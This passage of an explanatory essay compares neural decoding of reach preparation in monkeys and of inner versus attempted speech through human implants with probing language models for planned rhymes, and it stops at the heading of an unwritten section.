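# What neural speech and intention decoding can teach about probing language models for plans

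## What is a plan, and how could one be read from activity?

Neural decoding is the prediction of something about a person or an animal, such as the direction of an arm movement or the word a patient is trying to say, from recordings of brain activity. Probing a language model is much the same, but uses the numbers the model computes before it outputs a word. In some of the most discussed results in both fields, activity predicts an action that has not happened yet. Many authors call such activity an intention or a plan. Whether they are right depends on what else the activity does and what else it might reflect.

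In the classic case, a monkey rests its hand on a point at the centre of a touchscreen. A target appears in one of eight places, 130 mm away, and the monkey must wait up to a second until the target suddenly grows. This is the go cue, the signal that the monkey may reach, and its hand starts to move about a quarter of a second later. Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) used this version of a long-established task in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*. During the delay period between target and go cue, many neurons in the motor and premotor cortex fire at rates that depend on where the target is, so a researcher can predict the reach while the arm is still at rest. It is harder to tell what the activity is for. It might set the reach up, but Lara and colleagues list other readings that researchers have defended: it might hold the arm back until the go cue, help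 without being necessary, or belong to a higher-level kind of planning that simple reaches do not need.

Suppose a language model is given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and a line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses this example and gives "and hoped that dawn would end the night" as a good second line. In the paper's experiments, the rhyme comes about eight tokens (words or pieces of words) after the line break. A model could have selected *night* before it writes *and*, or it could write a passable line without having selected an ending and find a rhyme only when the line is about to close. The finished couplet might look the same either way.

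### Hidden states, layers and positions

The activity of a language model is easier to describe than that of a brain. A transformer, the usual design, turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, describe a layer as something that reads the vectors and adds to them. One addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The other comes from a small network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling,

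h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output,

so the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have written into it.

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. A complete recording of a model is therefore a grid of vectors, with layers along one axis and positions along the other. Ma and Rui count positions from the line break, which is itself a token, at position 0. *Fright* is at position −1 in Qwen and Llama, two of the model families they tested, and at −2 in Gemma, where the comma at the end of the line is a separate token.

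The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the top vector at the last position. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new column of the grid. The old columns don't change, because attention in these models only reaches backwards. A hidden state at the line break can therefore affect a rhyme eight tokens later in two ways. Attention can carry information from it to later positions, or it can change the words in between, which then become input.

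The layers of a language model are successive transformations of a representation, so a profile across layers is not a time course. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) therefore warns against treating early layers as earlier moments and looking among the layers for something like the delay period in monkey experiments.

### How a decoder or a probe learns

A decoder (the word for brains) or a probe (the word for language models) is a separate, usually much smaller model. It needs a set of examples in which both the activity and the outcome are on record. The simplest common form, and the one Ma and Rui use, is

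p = softmax(Wh + b).

Here h is the recorded activity, W is a table with one row of weights per possible outcome, and b holds one constant per outcome. Multiplying a row of W by h and adding the constant gives that outcome a score z. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, giving outcome k a probability of e^z_k / Σ e^z_j, where the sum runs over all outcomes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts W and b in small steps to raise the probability of the outcomes that occurred.

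For the monkey, h would be the firing rates of the recorded neurons and the outcomes would be the eight targets. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) use a motor-cortex recording of 164 neurons as a demonstration. With that many neurons, W would hold 8 × 164 = 1,312 weights. Their decoders had a richer task, predicting the changing velocity of a cursor, and used 14 successive time bins of 50 milliseconds, or 2,296 numbers for each prediction. For the couplets, h is one hidden state and the possible outcomes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The right answer is the word the model went on to put at the end of the line, whether or not it was a good rhyme. Ma and Rui trained separate probes for different layers and positions.

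A decoder's accuracy on its own training examples means very little. Hidden states in large models have thousands of entries, and a linear probe with more entries than examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Glaser and colleagues call the general problem overfitting, which means that the decoder learns noise specific to its training data. The remedy is to measure accuracy on examples held out from training. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200 others. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The size of the test set still limits precision. An accuracy of 50% on 200 couplets has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

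Held-out accuracy then has to be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy a decoder could reach while ignoring the brain. With eight equally frequent targets, the chance level is 12.5%. If half of all trials had the same target, a decoder that always named that target would score 50%, so the chance level has to reflect how frequent each outcome is. Because some words are much more common than others, Ma and Rui compared probes on ordinary text with a baseline that used only word frequencies. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than the baseline.

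### Four claims, from prediction to planning

Suppose a probe reads *night* from the hidden state at the line break, and the model then ends the next line with *night*. Held-out accuracy above chance is enough to support the conclusion that the state predicts the output, but showing that the model has a plan takes much more evidence.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on the model's hidden state at the 6 to predict the number four places later can correctly return 14 every time. Yet the model needs only the current number and the rule "add two", so it need not represent 14 until it has written 12. The probe has detected the 6 and learned from its training examples that 14 goes with it.

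A stronger claim is that the state holds the future output in a form that simpler information does not explain. In the counting case the simpler information is the current number, and in the couplet it is the word *fright*. If the state merely carries the sound of *fright*, a probe can still do fairly well by guessing common words that end in *-ight*. In the monkey's case the target is visible throughout the delay, so neurons that respond to seeing it would also predict the reach. For language models the obvious check is an input-only baseline, a predictor that gets the prompt but no hidden state. But as Sion points out, the input to a deterministic model fixes its hidden states, so a state never contains information that the prompt lacks. A sufficiently powerful predictor, such as a second copy of the model, would recover the output from the prompt alone. The comparison is therefore informative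 only with predictors that do less computation than the model, and it bears on how far the model has already computed its answer when the state is read.

Neither claim implies that the state affects the later output. In an example from Glaser and colleagues, the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the limbs, may carry information about a movement before the movement starts, because the motor cortex sends it a copy of the command. A decoder there could predict the movement from activity that does not produce it. The next claim is that the state causes the later output. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, and their definition requires an internal representation of a particular word or concept that causes the model to output it at least two tokens later.

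Testing this requires intervening on the model. In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state in one run with the state from another, such as a run whose first line ends in a different sound, and see whether the rhyme changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the state. Ma and Rui distinguish what a probe finds ("planning-compatible representations") from what patching confirms ("causally active planning sites"). The distinction matters because in most of their models, swapping the state at the line break barely affected the rhyme. Barez and colleagues treat steering as evidence of causal influence but caution that it can disturb several things at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

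Editing the counting model's state could also wrongly suggest a plan. If a researcher overwrites its state at the 6 with the state from a run that has reached 16, it may well continue 18, 20, 22, 24. The changes in the earlier numbers are enough to explain the change in the fourth, so the result doesn't show that the model had stored 24. To check for a stored number, the researcher could feed the model its original continuation, 8, 10, 12, after the overwrite. If it then writes 14, the edit had affected the fourth number through the numbers in between.

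The most demanding claim is that a model plans backward, which Hanna and Ameisen use to mean that the same representation of the later word also shapes the words leading up to it, so that the later word fits when it comes. Given the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent *Austin* at *Texas*, and removing that representation may stop it from writing *Austin* later. That would be forward planning only, because the word in between, *is*, would be the same for any capital. After "Someone who handles financial records is", however, the next word should be *an* if the model is going to write *accountant* and *a* if it is going to write *bookkeeper*. If a representation of *accountant* causes the model to write *an*, the model is planning backward.

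One can object that *an accountant* is practically a single unit, so a model that outputs it in two pieces hasn't planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a case where this objection is much less plausible. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the choice between *is* and *are* depends on a number the model hasn't written yet. The reply seems fair, but it only supports planning across two tokens, and writing a couplet requires planning further ahead.

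Papers use the word "plan" differently. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating an early representation of the goal, and backward planning as using that representation to choose the words leading up to it. It counts planning as successful only if the representation affects the final word and the intermediate words make that word more likely. The plan can also be for a family of rhymes rather than a particular word. In all these papers, a plan is something in the model's hidden states, not something the model writes out in its answer.

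Neuroscientists usually use a weaker criterion. They would call activity preparatory if it sets up the coming reach, and a single quick reach has no obvious intermediate steps for a plan to shape. Speech is more like the couplet, because an English speaker rounds the lips for the vowel of *stew* while still pronouncing the *s*. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that only the monkey prepares after testing the language model for backward planning and the monkey only for causation.

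### Recording a brain and recording a model

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Chris Olah, describes how studying an artificial network differs in practice from studying a brain. A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and the neurons stay the same between recordings. The researcher can also inspect the strength of every connection. Neuroscientists can silence or activate some neurons with light, but a researcher can set any neuron in an artificial network to any value. Two laboratories can also study the same network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

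The ability to rerun a model exactly probably matters most for studying plans. Given the same prompt, a model goes through the same hidden states, apart from tiny numerical differences. A researcher can therefore edit one vector, leave everything else alone, and attribute the difference in the output to the edit. Researchers also have a record of the whole input, which makes an input-only baseline possible. Nobody has a comparable record of what a monkey has seen, learned and felt before a trial.

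Brain recordings capture very little of the brain's activity. The usual implant for recording single neurons has about 100 needles, each about a millimetre long, according to *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS*. The sample also drifts, because implants move and degrade and because neurons change. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* reports that baseline firing rates can change within minutes and that what a neuron responds to often changes over days, so implants often need daily recalibration. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* covers two people with paralysis who steered a cursor with fixed decoders for 142 and 28 days. A measure of how far their neural activity had shifted correlated with changes in their cursor control at 0.93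 and 0.72.

Brain activity recorded before a movement may also reflect small movements already under way. The monkeys in Lara and colleagues' study had learned to keep still, but in 2.2% of the trials with a go cue for one animal, and 1.3% for the other, the hand moved fast enough during the delay to invalidate the trial. Movements below the threshold stayed in the data. In a language model, the closest equivalent to movement is the text it has already written, because a probe applied a few words into the second line can use those words. A researcher can avoid this by recording at the line break, before the second line begins. Separating planning from movement is harder in monkeys, because most neurons that are active during the delay are also active during the reach.

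## How does motor cortex prepare a movement without making it?

Some neurons in motor cortex connect to the neurons that drive the muscles, either directly or through one other neuron, so it is puzzling that motor cortex can be so active during the delay period while the arm stays still. The standard explanation used to be that preparatory activity is a weak version of movement activity. On this view, a monkey about to reach to the right already has the pattern for a rightward reach in its motor cortex, but at a level too low to activate the muscles. After the go cue, the pattern grows until it crosses a threshold and the arm moves.

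If that were right, a neuron that fires most before rightward reaches should also fire most during them. Early experiments used only two directions, so a neuron's preference could only stay the same or reverse. Lara and colleagues recount that researchers took an unchanged preference as a sign of preparation and a reversed one as a sign of suppression. Experiments with more directions showed that preferences usually change in more complicated ways. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of four neurons that all fired most before rightward reaches and least before leftward ones. If movement had only strengthened a single pattern, the four would have kept responding alike, but most pairs among them no longer did once the arm was moving.

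### Changes that cancel out

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed an explanation that needs no threshold. Their monkeys made straight and curved reaches after a delay, and they treated muscle activity as a weighted sum of cortical activity:

X(t) = W N(t).

Here N(t) is the cortical activity at time t, X(t) is the muscle activity, and W is a table of weights. N holds principal components instead of single neurons. The first principal component is the direction in which the population's activity varies most, the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A few components can therefore summarize the activity of many neurons. Kaufman and colleagues fitted W to the movement period and then applied it to the delay period. The weights predicted almost no muscle activity, although the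 neurons were clearly responding. Most of the delay activity lay in the null space of W, the set of changes in N that W turns into zero.

In a simplified example with two neurons and one muscle, the muscle's drive is half the firing rate of neuron A plus the firing rate of neuron B. Both neurons fire 20 times a second at rest, so the drive is 0.5 × 20 + 20 = 30. Before a rightward reach, A speeds up by 10 and B slows down by 5, which gives 0.5 × 30 + 15 = 30. Before a leftward reach, A slows down by 10 and B speeds up by 5, and the drive is again 30. A researcher who records both neurons can tell which reach is coming, even though the muscle's drive hasn't changed. If both neurons then speed up by 10, the drive rises to 45 and the arm moves. Under the older view, both neurons would speed up slightly during preparation, perhaps by 2 each. That would raise the drive to 33, and something further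 down would have to keep that increase from moving the arm.

We can write any change in activity as a pair, with the change in A first and the change in B second. Changes along the direction (2, −1) don't affect the drive to the muscle, so this direction is called output-null. The perpendicular direction, (1, 2), is output-potent, because activity that moves along it changes the drive. Any change is the sum of one part along each direction. For instance, the joint increase (10, 10) splits into an output-potent part, (6, 12), and an output-null part, (4, −2), and the whole change in drive comes from the output-potent part.

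Real motor cortex has far more room for such cancelling. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, point out that millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex and other motor areas influence about thirty muscles in the arm and hand, so many patterns of cortical activity must have the same effect on the muscles. Kaufman and colleagues also found evidence of cancelling between two cortical areas. Preparatory activity is weaker in the primary motor cortex than in the dorsal premotor cortex just in front of it, and premotor activity that cancels out on its way to the primary motor cortex accounts for most of the difference.

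### Do preparation and movement share dimensions?

In the example, preparation follows the direction (2, −1), and the reach has a small component, (4, −2), along the same line. Preparation could therefore use some of the same activity patterns as movement, as long as it avoids the few directions that drive muscles. Several models of motor cortex worked this way, and researchers had interpreted the 2014 result the same way. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether preparation and movement share these patterns.

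The researchers recorded 127 neurons from one monkey and 98 from another during delayed reaches to eight targets, and averaged each neuron's firing over trials with the same target. They compared a 300-millisecond preparatory epoch, starting 150 milliseconds after the target appeared, with an equally long movement epoch, starting 50 milliseconds before the hand moved, when muscle activity begins to change. For every pair of neurons, they measured how similarly the two responded in each epoch. Similarity during preparation explained only 11% of the variation in similarity during movement in one monkey and 9% in the other. Most neurons were active in both epochs, and a statistical test found no sign of two clusters, so the neurons had not split into one group for preparing and another for moving.

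Elsayed and colleagues then computed the top ten principal components of each epoch separately and measured the overlap with an alignment index:

A = Tr(D_moveᵀ C_prep D_move) / Σ σ_prep(i), with i running from 1 to 10.

C_prep is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, which shows how much each neuron's activity varies and how it varies with every other neuron's. The columns of D_move are the ten movement components. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so the numerator is the preparatory variance along the movement components. σ_prep(i) is the variance along the i-th preparatory component, so the denominator is the most preparatory variance that any ten directions could capture. The index is 1 if the two sets of components span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. When each epoch has only one component, the index equals the squared cosine of the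 angle between them. For preparation along (2, −1) and a reach along (1, 1), it is 0.1.

Both monkeys had an index close to zero, but this alone would mean little, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. If activity could spread equally across all 127 dimensions, ten random directions would capture on average 10/127 of it, or 8%. But neurons vary together, so real activity fills far fewer dimensions, and random directions within that smaller space overlap more. Elsayed and colleagues therefore estimated the covariance of the neurons over the whole task and drew 10,000 random sets of dimensions that followed it. The real index was lower than this baseline, so preparation and movement overlap less than two arbitrary samples of the same population's activity would. This suggests that something keeps them apart.

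The finding also held in earlier recordings with curved reaches and in the data that Kaufman and colleagues had used. Elsayed and colleagues simulated four existing models, and none reproduced it. Three of the models did keep preparatory activity from reaching the muscles, but that is a weaker result, because it only requires preparation to avoid the dimensions that drive muscles rather than all the dimensions of movement.

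Preparation still has to influence the movement. Elsayed and colleagues reduced the activity to two preparatory dimensions and four movement dimensions, then used a linear formula to predict the movement state from the state at the end of the preparatory epoch. The prediction explained 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other, and it also worked for reach directions left out of the fit. They concluded that the two stages are "orthogonal but linked", with activity flowing from the preparatory dimensions into the movement dimensions just before the hand moves.

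It is less clear that the high percentages are evidence of preparation. The target was in view throughout the delay, so activity that merely registered the target could probably support the same prediction. Ruling this out requires an experiment in which the target stays the same while the timing of the reach changes.

Neuroscientists often train a decoder on one part of a task and use it to interpret another. Elsayed and colleagues warn that this is appropriate only if the activity in both parts occupies overlapping dimensions. A decoder trained on reaching may fail to identify the target during the delay because it reads the wrong dimensions, while a decoder trained on the delay identifies it easily. The first decoder's failure would show that the movement pattern is absent, but it would not show whether the monkey has prepared.

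### Three ways to start the same reach

Lara and colleagues used this separation to measure preparation and movement activity at the same moment. When a neuron fires just before the hand moves, it is hard to tell whether it is finishing the preparation or starting the movement. Because the two sets of dimensions are at right angles, one can measure each contribution separately, even if every neuron takes part in both.

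Lara and colleagues trained two monkeys to make nearly the same reaches in three situations, mixed at random. The colour of the central point showed which one applied. In the cue-initiated situation, the monkey waited for the go cue. In the self-initiated situation, it could reach as soon as the target appeared, but the reward grew from one drop of juice to eight over 1.2 seconds. The monkeys typically waited a little under a second. In what they call the quasi-automatic situation, the target appeared 40 millimetres from the hand and immediately slid outwards, and the monkey had to catch it before it left the screen. The hand started moving after about 200 milliseconds on average, and in some trials the muscles became active after only 90 to 110 milliseconds.

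The rival accounts of delay activity make different predictions for the last two situations.

| If delay activity is … | When the monkey chooses its moment | When the target escapes at once |
|---|---|---|
| preparation that every reach needs | it grows as the reach approaches | it appears briefly before the reach |
| helpful, but dispensable in a hurry | it grows as the reach approaches | it may be missing |
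| suppression of the reach | it fades as the reach approaches | it is missing |
| a product of the imposed delay | it is weak or follows another pattern | it is missing |

Lara and colleagues chose the dimensions using only cue-initiated trials, so that data from the other two situations could not influence the choice. In one monkey, twelve preparatory dimensions captured 80% of the variance during the delay and 3% during movement, while twelve movement dimensions captured 85% of the variance during movement and 3% during the delay. The other monkey's figures were similar. Muscle activity was nearly identical across the three situations, with correlations of 0.96 or more, so a different reach alone could not explain a difference in neural activity.

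When the monkeys chose their own moment, activity in the preparatory dimensions started weak and grew as the reach approached. When they had to catch the target, it rose quickly and peaked just before the hand moved, at a slightly higher level than in the other situations. It led activity in the movement dimensions by only 33 milliseconds in one monkey and 42 in the other. Shortly before the reach, the pattern across the eight reach directions was almost the same with and without a delay (correlations of 0.99 and 0.91 in the two main preparatory dimensions). The result held when Lara and colleagues kept only the fastest half of the trials, so a few slow reaches could not have produced it.

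This is strong evidence against explaining preparatory activity as suppression or as an artefact of the delay. It also counts against the idea that preparation is a slow, deliberate stage that must finish before a movement can begin. An earlier experiment by Ames and colleagues had seemed to show that monkeys skip the preparatory state when there is no delay. Lara and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to timing. In a hurried reach, they argue, the preparatory pattern matures after movement activity has begun, so the population as a whole never passes through the state seen during a delay. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* offers a compatible explanation, based on a model of the circuit between the thalamus and the cortex. In the model, preparation has to be accurate only in the dimensions that will affect the coming movement, and activity in these settles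 within about 50 milliseconds. Activity in the other dimensions can differ after long and short delays.

The self-initiated reaches also help test whether delay activity is simply a response to the target. The target was in view from the start, yet the activity came late. However, the target on these trials kept growing, in step with the reward, so a response to its size or to the expected juice might have grown too. Lara and colleagues compared early and late reaches and found that the activity seemed to develop in much the same way a few hundred milliseconds before each. A response to size or reward should instead have depended on how long the target had been visible. They still call the activity only "putatively" preparatory, because they had no way to disturb the preparatory dimensions without affecting the rest of the cortex. Disrupting premotor cortex as a whole does remove the faster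 reaction that a delay allows.

### Where the monkey looks, and what the weights mean

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, suggested instead that the change in neurons' preferences between the delay and the reach might reflect gaze and attention, and that the null space might have little to do with holding back the arm. Kaufman and colleagues required their monkeys to look at the centre of the screen during the delay and let them look at the target once the reach began. Gaze direction affects how neurons in both premotor and primary motor cortex respond, and the activity of some premotor neurons depends on the focus of attention even when it differs from the goal of the movement. During the delay, the monkeys looked at the centre while attending at least partly to the target and preparing to reach for it. During the reach, their gaze, attention and movement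 could all be directed at the target.

Lebedev's other reason for doubt is an older result by Georgopoulos and colleagues. They weighted each neuron's preferred direction by an amount that depended on its firing rate, then added the weighted directions together. This sum is also a linear readout, and during a delay it pointed in the direction of the coming reach. Their monkeys could look wherever they liked. Lebedev considers two explanations for the conflict. Enforced fixation may have distorted the newer result, or the monkeys in the older studies may have looked at the target during both the delay and the reach, which would have made the two periods seem more alike than they were. He suggests running the null-space analysis on the older data, and making monkeys fixate the same point throughout, including during the reach.

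The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because one readout estimates a direction in space and the other estimates muscle activity. A researcher can decode the direction of a reach from delay activity even if none of that activity reaches the arm, as with neurons A and B in the example. The task that Elsayed and colleagues describe produced the same separation without a fixation rule, so enforced fixation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But dropping the rule doesn't control for gaze, because monkeys that are free to look anywhere may still move their eyes at a typical moment before each reach. Lara and colleagues' monkeys could likewise have shifted their attention to the target shortly before reaching in all three situations. Constant fixation, which Lebedev proposes, would settle more than either design.

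Lebedev's last objection is that Kaufman and colleagues treat the fitted weights, W, as an approximation to the real connections from cortex to muscles. Regression only finds weights that fit, and a neuron can get a large weight because it shares an input with the muscle. Lebedev adds that it would be unsurprising if a formula fitted to one period of a task gave no meaningful output in another. Decoders for walking forwards typically fail when the animal walks backwards, and nobody concludes from this that the activity has moved into a null space.

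The random baseline partly addresses this. If the formula merely failed to generalise, preparation and movement should overlap about as much as expected by chance, but Elsayed and colleagues found less overlap than that. Their comparison also doesn't depend on W or the muscles, but it cannot show that the dimensions of movement are the ones the spinal cord responds to.

A brain–computer interface removes this uncertainty because the experimenter chooses the readout. Hennig and colleagues had three monkeys move a cursor with the activity of 85 to 94 recorded units (single neurons or small groups) in the motor cortex. They reduced the activity to ten dimensions and connected two of them to the cursor's velocity, so the other eight were output-null by construction. Assuming that the brain avoids unnecessary firing gave poor predictions of the distribution of null activity, with an error of 73%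 on a scale where 100% is a complete mismatch. Assuming that null activity varies independently of the cursor didn't work well either. The best predictions came from assuming that null activity depends on the output-potent activity that accompanies it. Output-null dimensions therefore exist in this setting, but the brain cannot use them freely. The experiment provides less evidence about preparation, since the analysis covered moments when the cursor was already moving.

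### Preparing to follow a moving target

Eye movements are a harder test of how general the null-space account is. When the eyes are about to jump from one point to another, neurons in the brainstem block the movement until signals from higher in the brain are strong enough to silence them. The older threshold idea fits this case well. Smooth pursuit, in which the eyes follow a moving object, does not seem to use this mechanism. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) asked whether pursuit relies on a null space.

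Darlington and Lisberger recorded 146 neurons from two monkeys in the part of the frontal eye fields that controls pursuit. In each trial, the monkey looked at a still spot for 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, and then a target moved. In some blocks, the target always moved in the same direction, so the monkey could prepare, and many neurons gradually fired faster while the eyes were still. They fitted a linear readout to pursuit in eight directions, checked that it also predicted eye velocity in the single-direction blocks, and then applied it to the preparatory activity. Under the null-space account of arm movements, the predicted velocity should be near zero. Instead, the readout predicted an eye movement of 2.9 degrees per second on average, in roughly the direction the target would move, although the eyes were not moving.

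The preparatory and pursuit dimensions partly overlapped. The angle between their leading components was 65 degrees, and Darlington and Lisberger could rule out both 0 degrees (identical) and 90 degrees (orthogonal). For those two components alone, the angle corresponds to an alignment index of about 0.18. The partial change in dimensions between preparation and pursuit seemed to come from a smaller group of neurons that behaved in opposite ways before and during pursuit. Elsayed and colleagues found no such groups in the arm area.

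Darlington and Lisberger think that these neurons control how strongly the eyes respond to motion. To test this, they moved the spot at 5 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second while the monkey was still waiting. The eyes followed this brief movement more strongly when it came later in the wait, and the neurons also fired more strongly later in the wait. The eyes also followed it more strongly when the monkey expected fast targets (3.0 degrees per second, against 2.3 when it expected slow ones), and preparatory firing changed in the same way. If the cortex sets a gain that multiplies the motion the eyes see, preparatory firing can raise the gain without moving the eyes, because the gain multiplies zero until something moves.

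Electrical stimulation of the area makes the eyes move smoothly even without a moving target, which fits this explanation badly. Darlington and Lisberger reply that such stimulation is artificial and drives the brainstem simply because the area is connected to it. That is plausible, but the same reply would weaken many arguments based on stimulation.

The gain account also shows how a fitted W can mislead. Suppose that a target moves at 15 degrees per second and the gain is 0.8, so the eyes move at 12. A regression fitted to trials like this multiplies the neurons' gain signal by 15. During fixation the gain might be 0.2, so the regression predicts 3 degrees per second, but the target and the eyes are still. The readout was accurate during pursuit because the target was moving. Lebedev's complaint that regression weights are not connections applies here too. A readout above zero doesn't prove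 that activity has an effect, just as a readout of zero doesn't prove that it has none.

Darlington and Lisberger do not conclude that the account of reaching is wrong. Pursuit is a fast response to something seen, so adjusting the strength of that response is a sensible way to prepare. Motor cortex connects much more directly to the arm muscles, and changes that cancel out may be the only safe way for it to be active without causing movement. Darlington and Lisberger also allow that one system could use both mechanisms. Some spinal cord neurons are also active before arm movements and might be adjusting the strength of reflexes.

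### Null activity that is not preparation

Later work has widened the role of output-null activity. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (Churchland and Shenoy, 2024) reviews how the idea began as an explanation of delay activity and became just as important for understanding activity during movement. The list of proposed functions is still growing. *When preparation pays off* (Churchland, 2024) comments on a modelling study that derives preparation from general principles of control. Churchland explains that, in this framework, preparation is one case of inputs changing the motor cortex in ways that don't affect its output now but help later. The same may happen when an animal corrects a movement, cancels it or strings several together.

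Ames and Churchland (2019), in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*, recorded from 1,150 units in both halves of the motor cortex while monkeys pedalled with one hand at a time. Each half mainly controls the opposite arm, and the muscles were active almost only when their own arm pedalled, but most neurons were active whichever arm was working. The signals for the two arms occupied separate dimensions, so a decoder fitted to the muscles of one arm ignored activity related to the other. This supports the view that the motor cortex can be active without moving an arm. The gaze objection is weak here because the monkeys did the same task with either hand, and Ames and Churchland compared the neurons' responses in the middle cycles, when the pedalling was well under way. But the result makes it harder to recognise a plan by its location, because activity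 that has no effect on an arm could be preparing that arm's next movement or moving the other arm.

The division into two stages is also a simplification. Lara and colleagues noticed that the preparatory dimensions shifted slightly during the delay. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* tracks such changes from moment to moment, both when an animal performs an action and when it watches one. An instruction briefly shifted the pattern in a similar way in both cases, so at least that part of the response cannot be specific to preparing one's own movement.

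Other researchers now apply the separation to new questions. *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching* uses it to study reaches with incomplete information about the goal. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extends it from the motor cortex to regions across the brain, in a task that ends with a lick. It defines the movement dimensions as those that best match activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, rather than inferring everything from muscles. In *Preparatory encoding of diverse features of intended movement*, people with recordings from the motor cortex controlled a computer cursor with preparatory activity. The system predicted the direction of each intended movement in advance, so the cursor could respond quickly and at a pace the participants set.

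## How do speech implants tell inner speech from attempted speech?

Electrodes in the motor cortex can also restore speech to people with paralysis. The user tries to say a sentence, and a decoder turns the resulting brain activity into text. Researchers call this attempted speech, whether or not it produces sound. In inner speech, a person says words in their head without trying to speak. An implant that decoded inner speech as attempted speech could display words its user wanted to keep private. Comparing the two also helps researchers study intentions, because they can keep the word the same and change only whether the person is trying to say it.

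Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, compared inner and attempted speech in four people with implants in the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that contains motor and premotor areas. Three of them (T12, T15 and T16) could make sounds, but strangers could not understand their speech. The fourth, T17, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes. T16 had had a stroke, and the others had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

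The participants worked with seven one-syllable words that shared no speech sounds, including *ban*, *though* and *were*. They tried to say each word aloud, or mimed it. In three kinds of inner speech, they imagined making the movements, imagined the sound of speaking, or imagined listening. They also listened to recordings and read the words silently. In the attempted and inner speech trials, the word appeared above a red square, and the participants waited for the square to turn green and the word to disappear.

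In three of the four participants, a decoder using activity from the lower part of area 6v, a region that controls the face and mouth, identified the word more often than chance (14.3%) in all seven conditions. For T12, its accuracy was 97.9% when she tried to speak aloud and 72.6% when she imagined the movements. For T16, it was more accurate on words she merely heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say aloud (80.0%). So decoding a word from motor cortex is not enough to show that a person is preparing to say it.

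### Separate dimensions or a weaker copy?

Kunz and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how the motor cortex can represent a word without the person saying it. The first was that inner speech uses output-null dimensions, at right angles to those of attempted speech, much as monkeys prepare a reach in different dimensions from the ones they use to make it. The second was that inner and attempted speech share the same dimensions, but inner speech is too weak to set off a movement. This is a version of the threshold account that the reaching experiments had undermined.

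For each word and condition, Kunz and colleagues averaged the neural activity over half a second. They then subtracted the average of all seven words in that condition, leaving only the differences between words. The resulting patterns correlated strongly across conditions, except in one of T17's arrays. For example, *though* and *were* had similar patterns in every condition, while *though* and *ban* had opposing ones. The main difference between conditions was the size of the patterns. When T12 imagined the movements, the patterns for different words were about 52% as far apart as when she tried to say the words aloud. Inner speech, listening and reading therefore all looked like scaled-down copies of attempted speech.

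This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on arms, because the comparisons are different. Elsayed and colleagues compared a monkey's neural activity before and during a reach. In the inner speech trials, the participants were not about to speak, so the result doesn't show whether preparing a word uses the same dimensions as saying it. The comparison between imagined and real arm movements is a closer parallel.

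*Decoupling simultaneous motor imagination and execution via orthogonal ECoG neural representations* (Pollina, Struber and colleagues, 2026) compared real and imagined movement in a man with partial paralysis, using electrodes placed outside the brain's protective membrane. He reached or extended his wrist, or imagined doing so while keeping still. The alignment index, which measures how much the neural dimensions for real and imagined movement overlap, was about 0.75. This was higher than for random dimensions with the same covariance and lower than for dimensions from trials with shuffled labels. Four shared dimensions captured 76% of the variance of real movements and 65% of the variance of imagined ones, but each kind of movement also had its own dimensions. A decoder using only the dimensions specific to imagined movement identified which of the two movements he was imagining in 82%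 of trials, where chance was 50%.

Imagined arm movements thus fall between the two hypotheses, as earlier work also suggests. *Watch, Imagine, Attempt* reports overlapping but distinct neural patterns in two people with tetraplegia who watched, imagined or attempted reaches. In a study of two people with partial arm function, Johnson and colleagues found that decoders trained on imagined reaches failed on real ones. Decoders trained on real reaches worked when somebody else moved the participant's arm, and decoders trained on those passive movements worked on real reaches. The sensation of a moving arm may therefore explain part of the difference between imagined and real reaches. A paralysed person who attempts to speak feels less movement, or none, so their attempted and inner speech could look more alike than they would in someone who can speak normally.

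### From seven words to whole sentences

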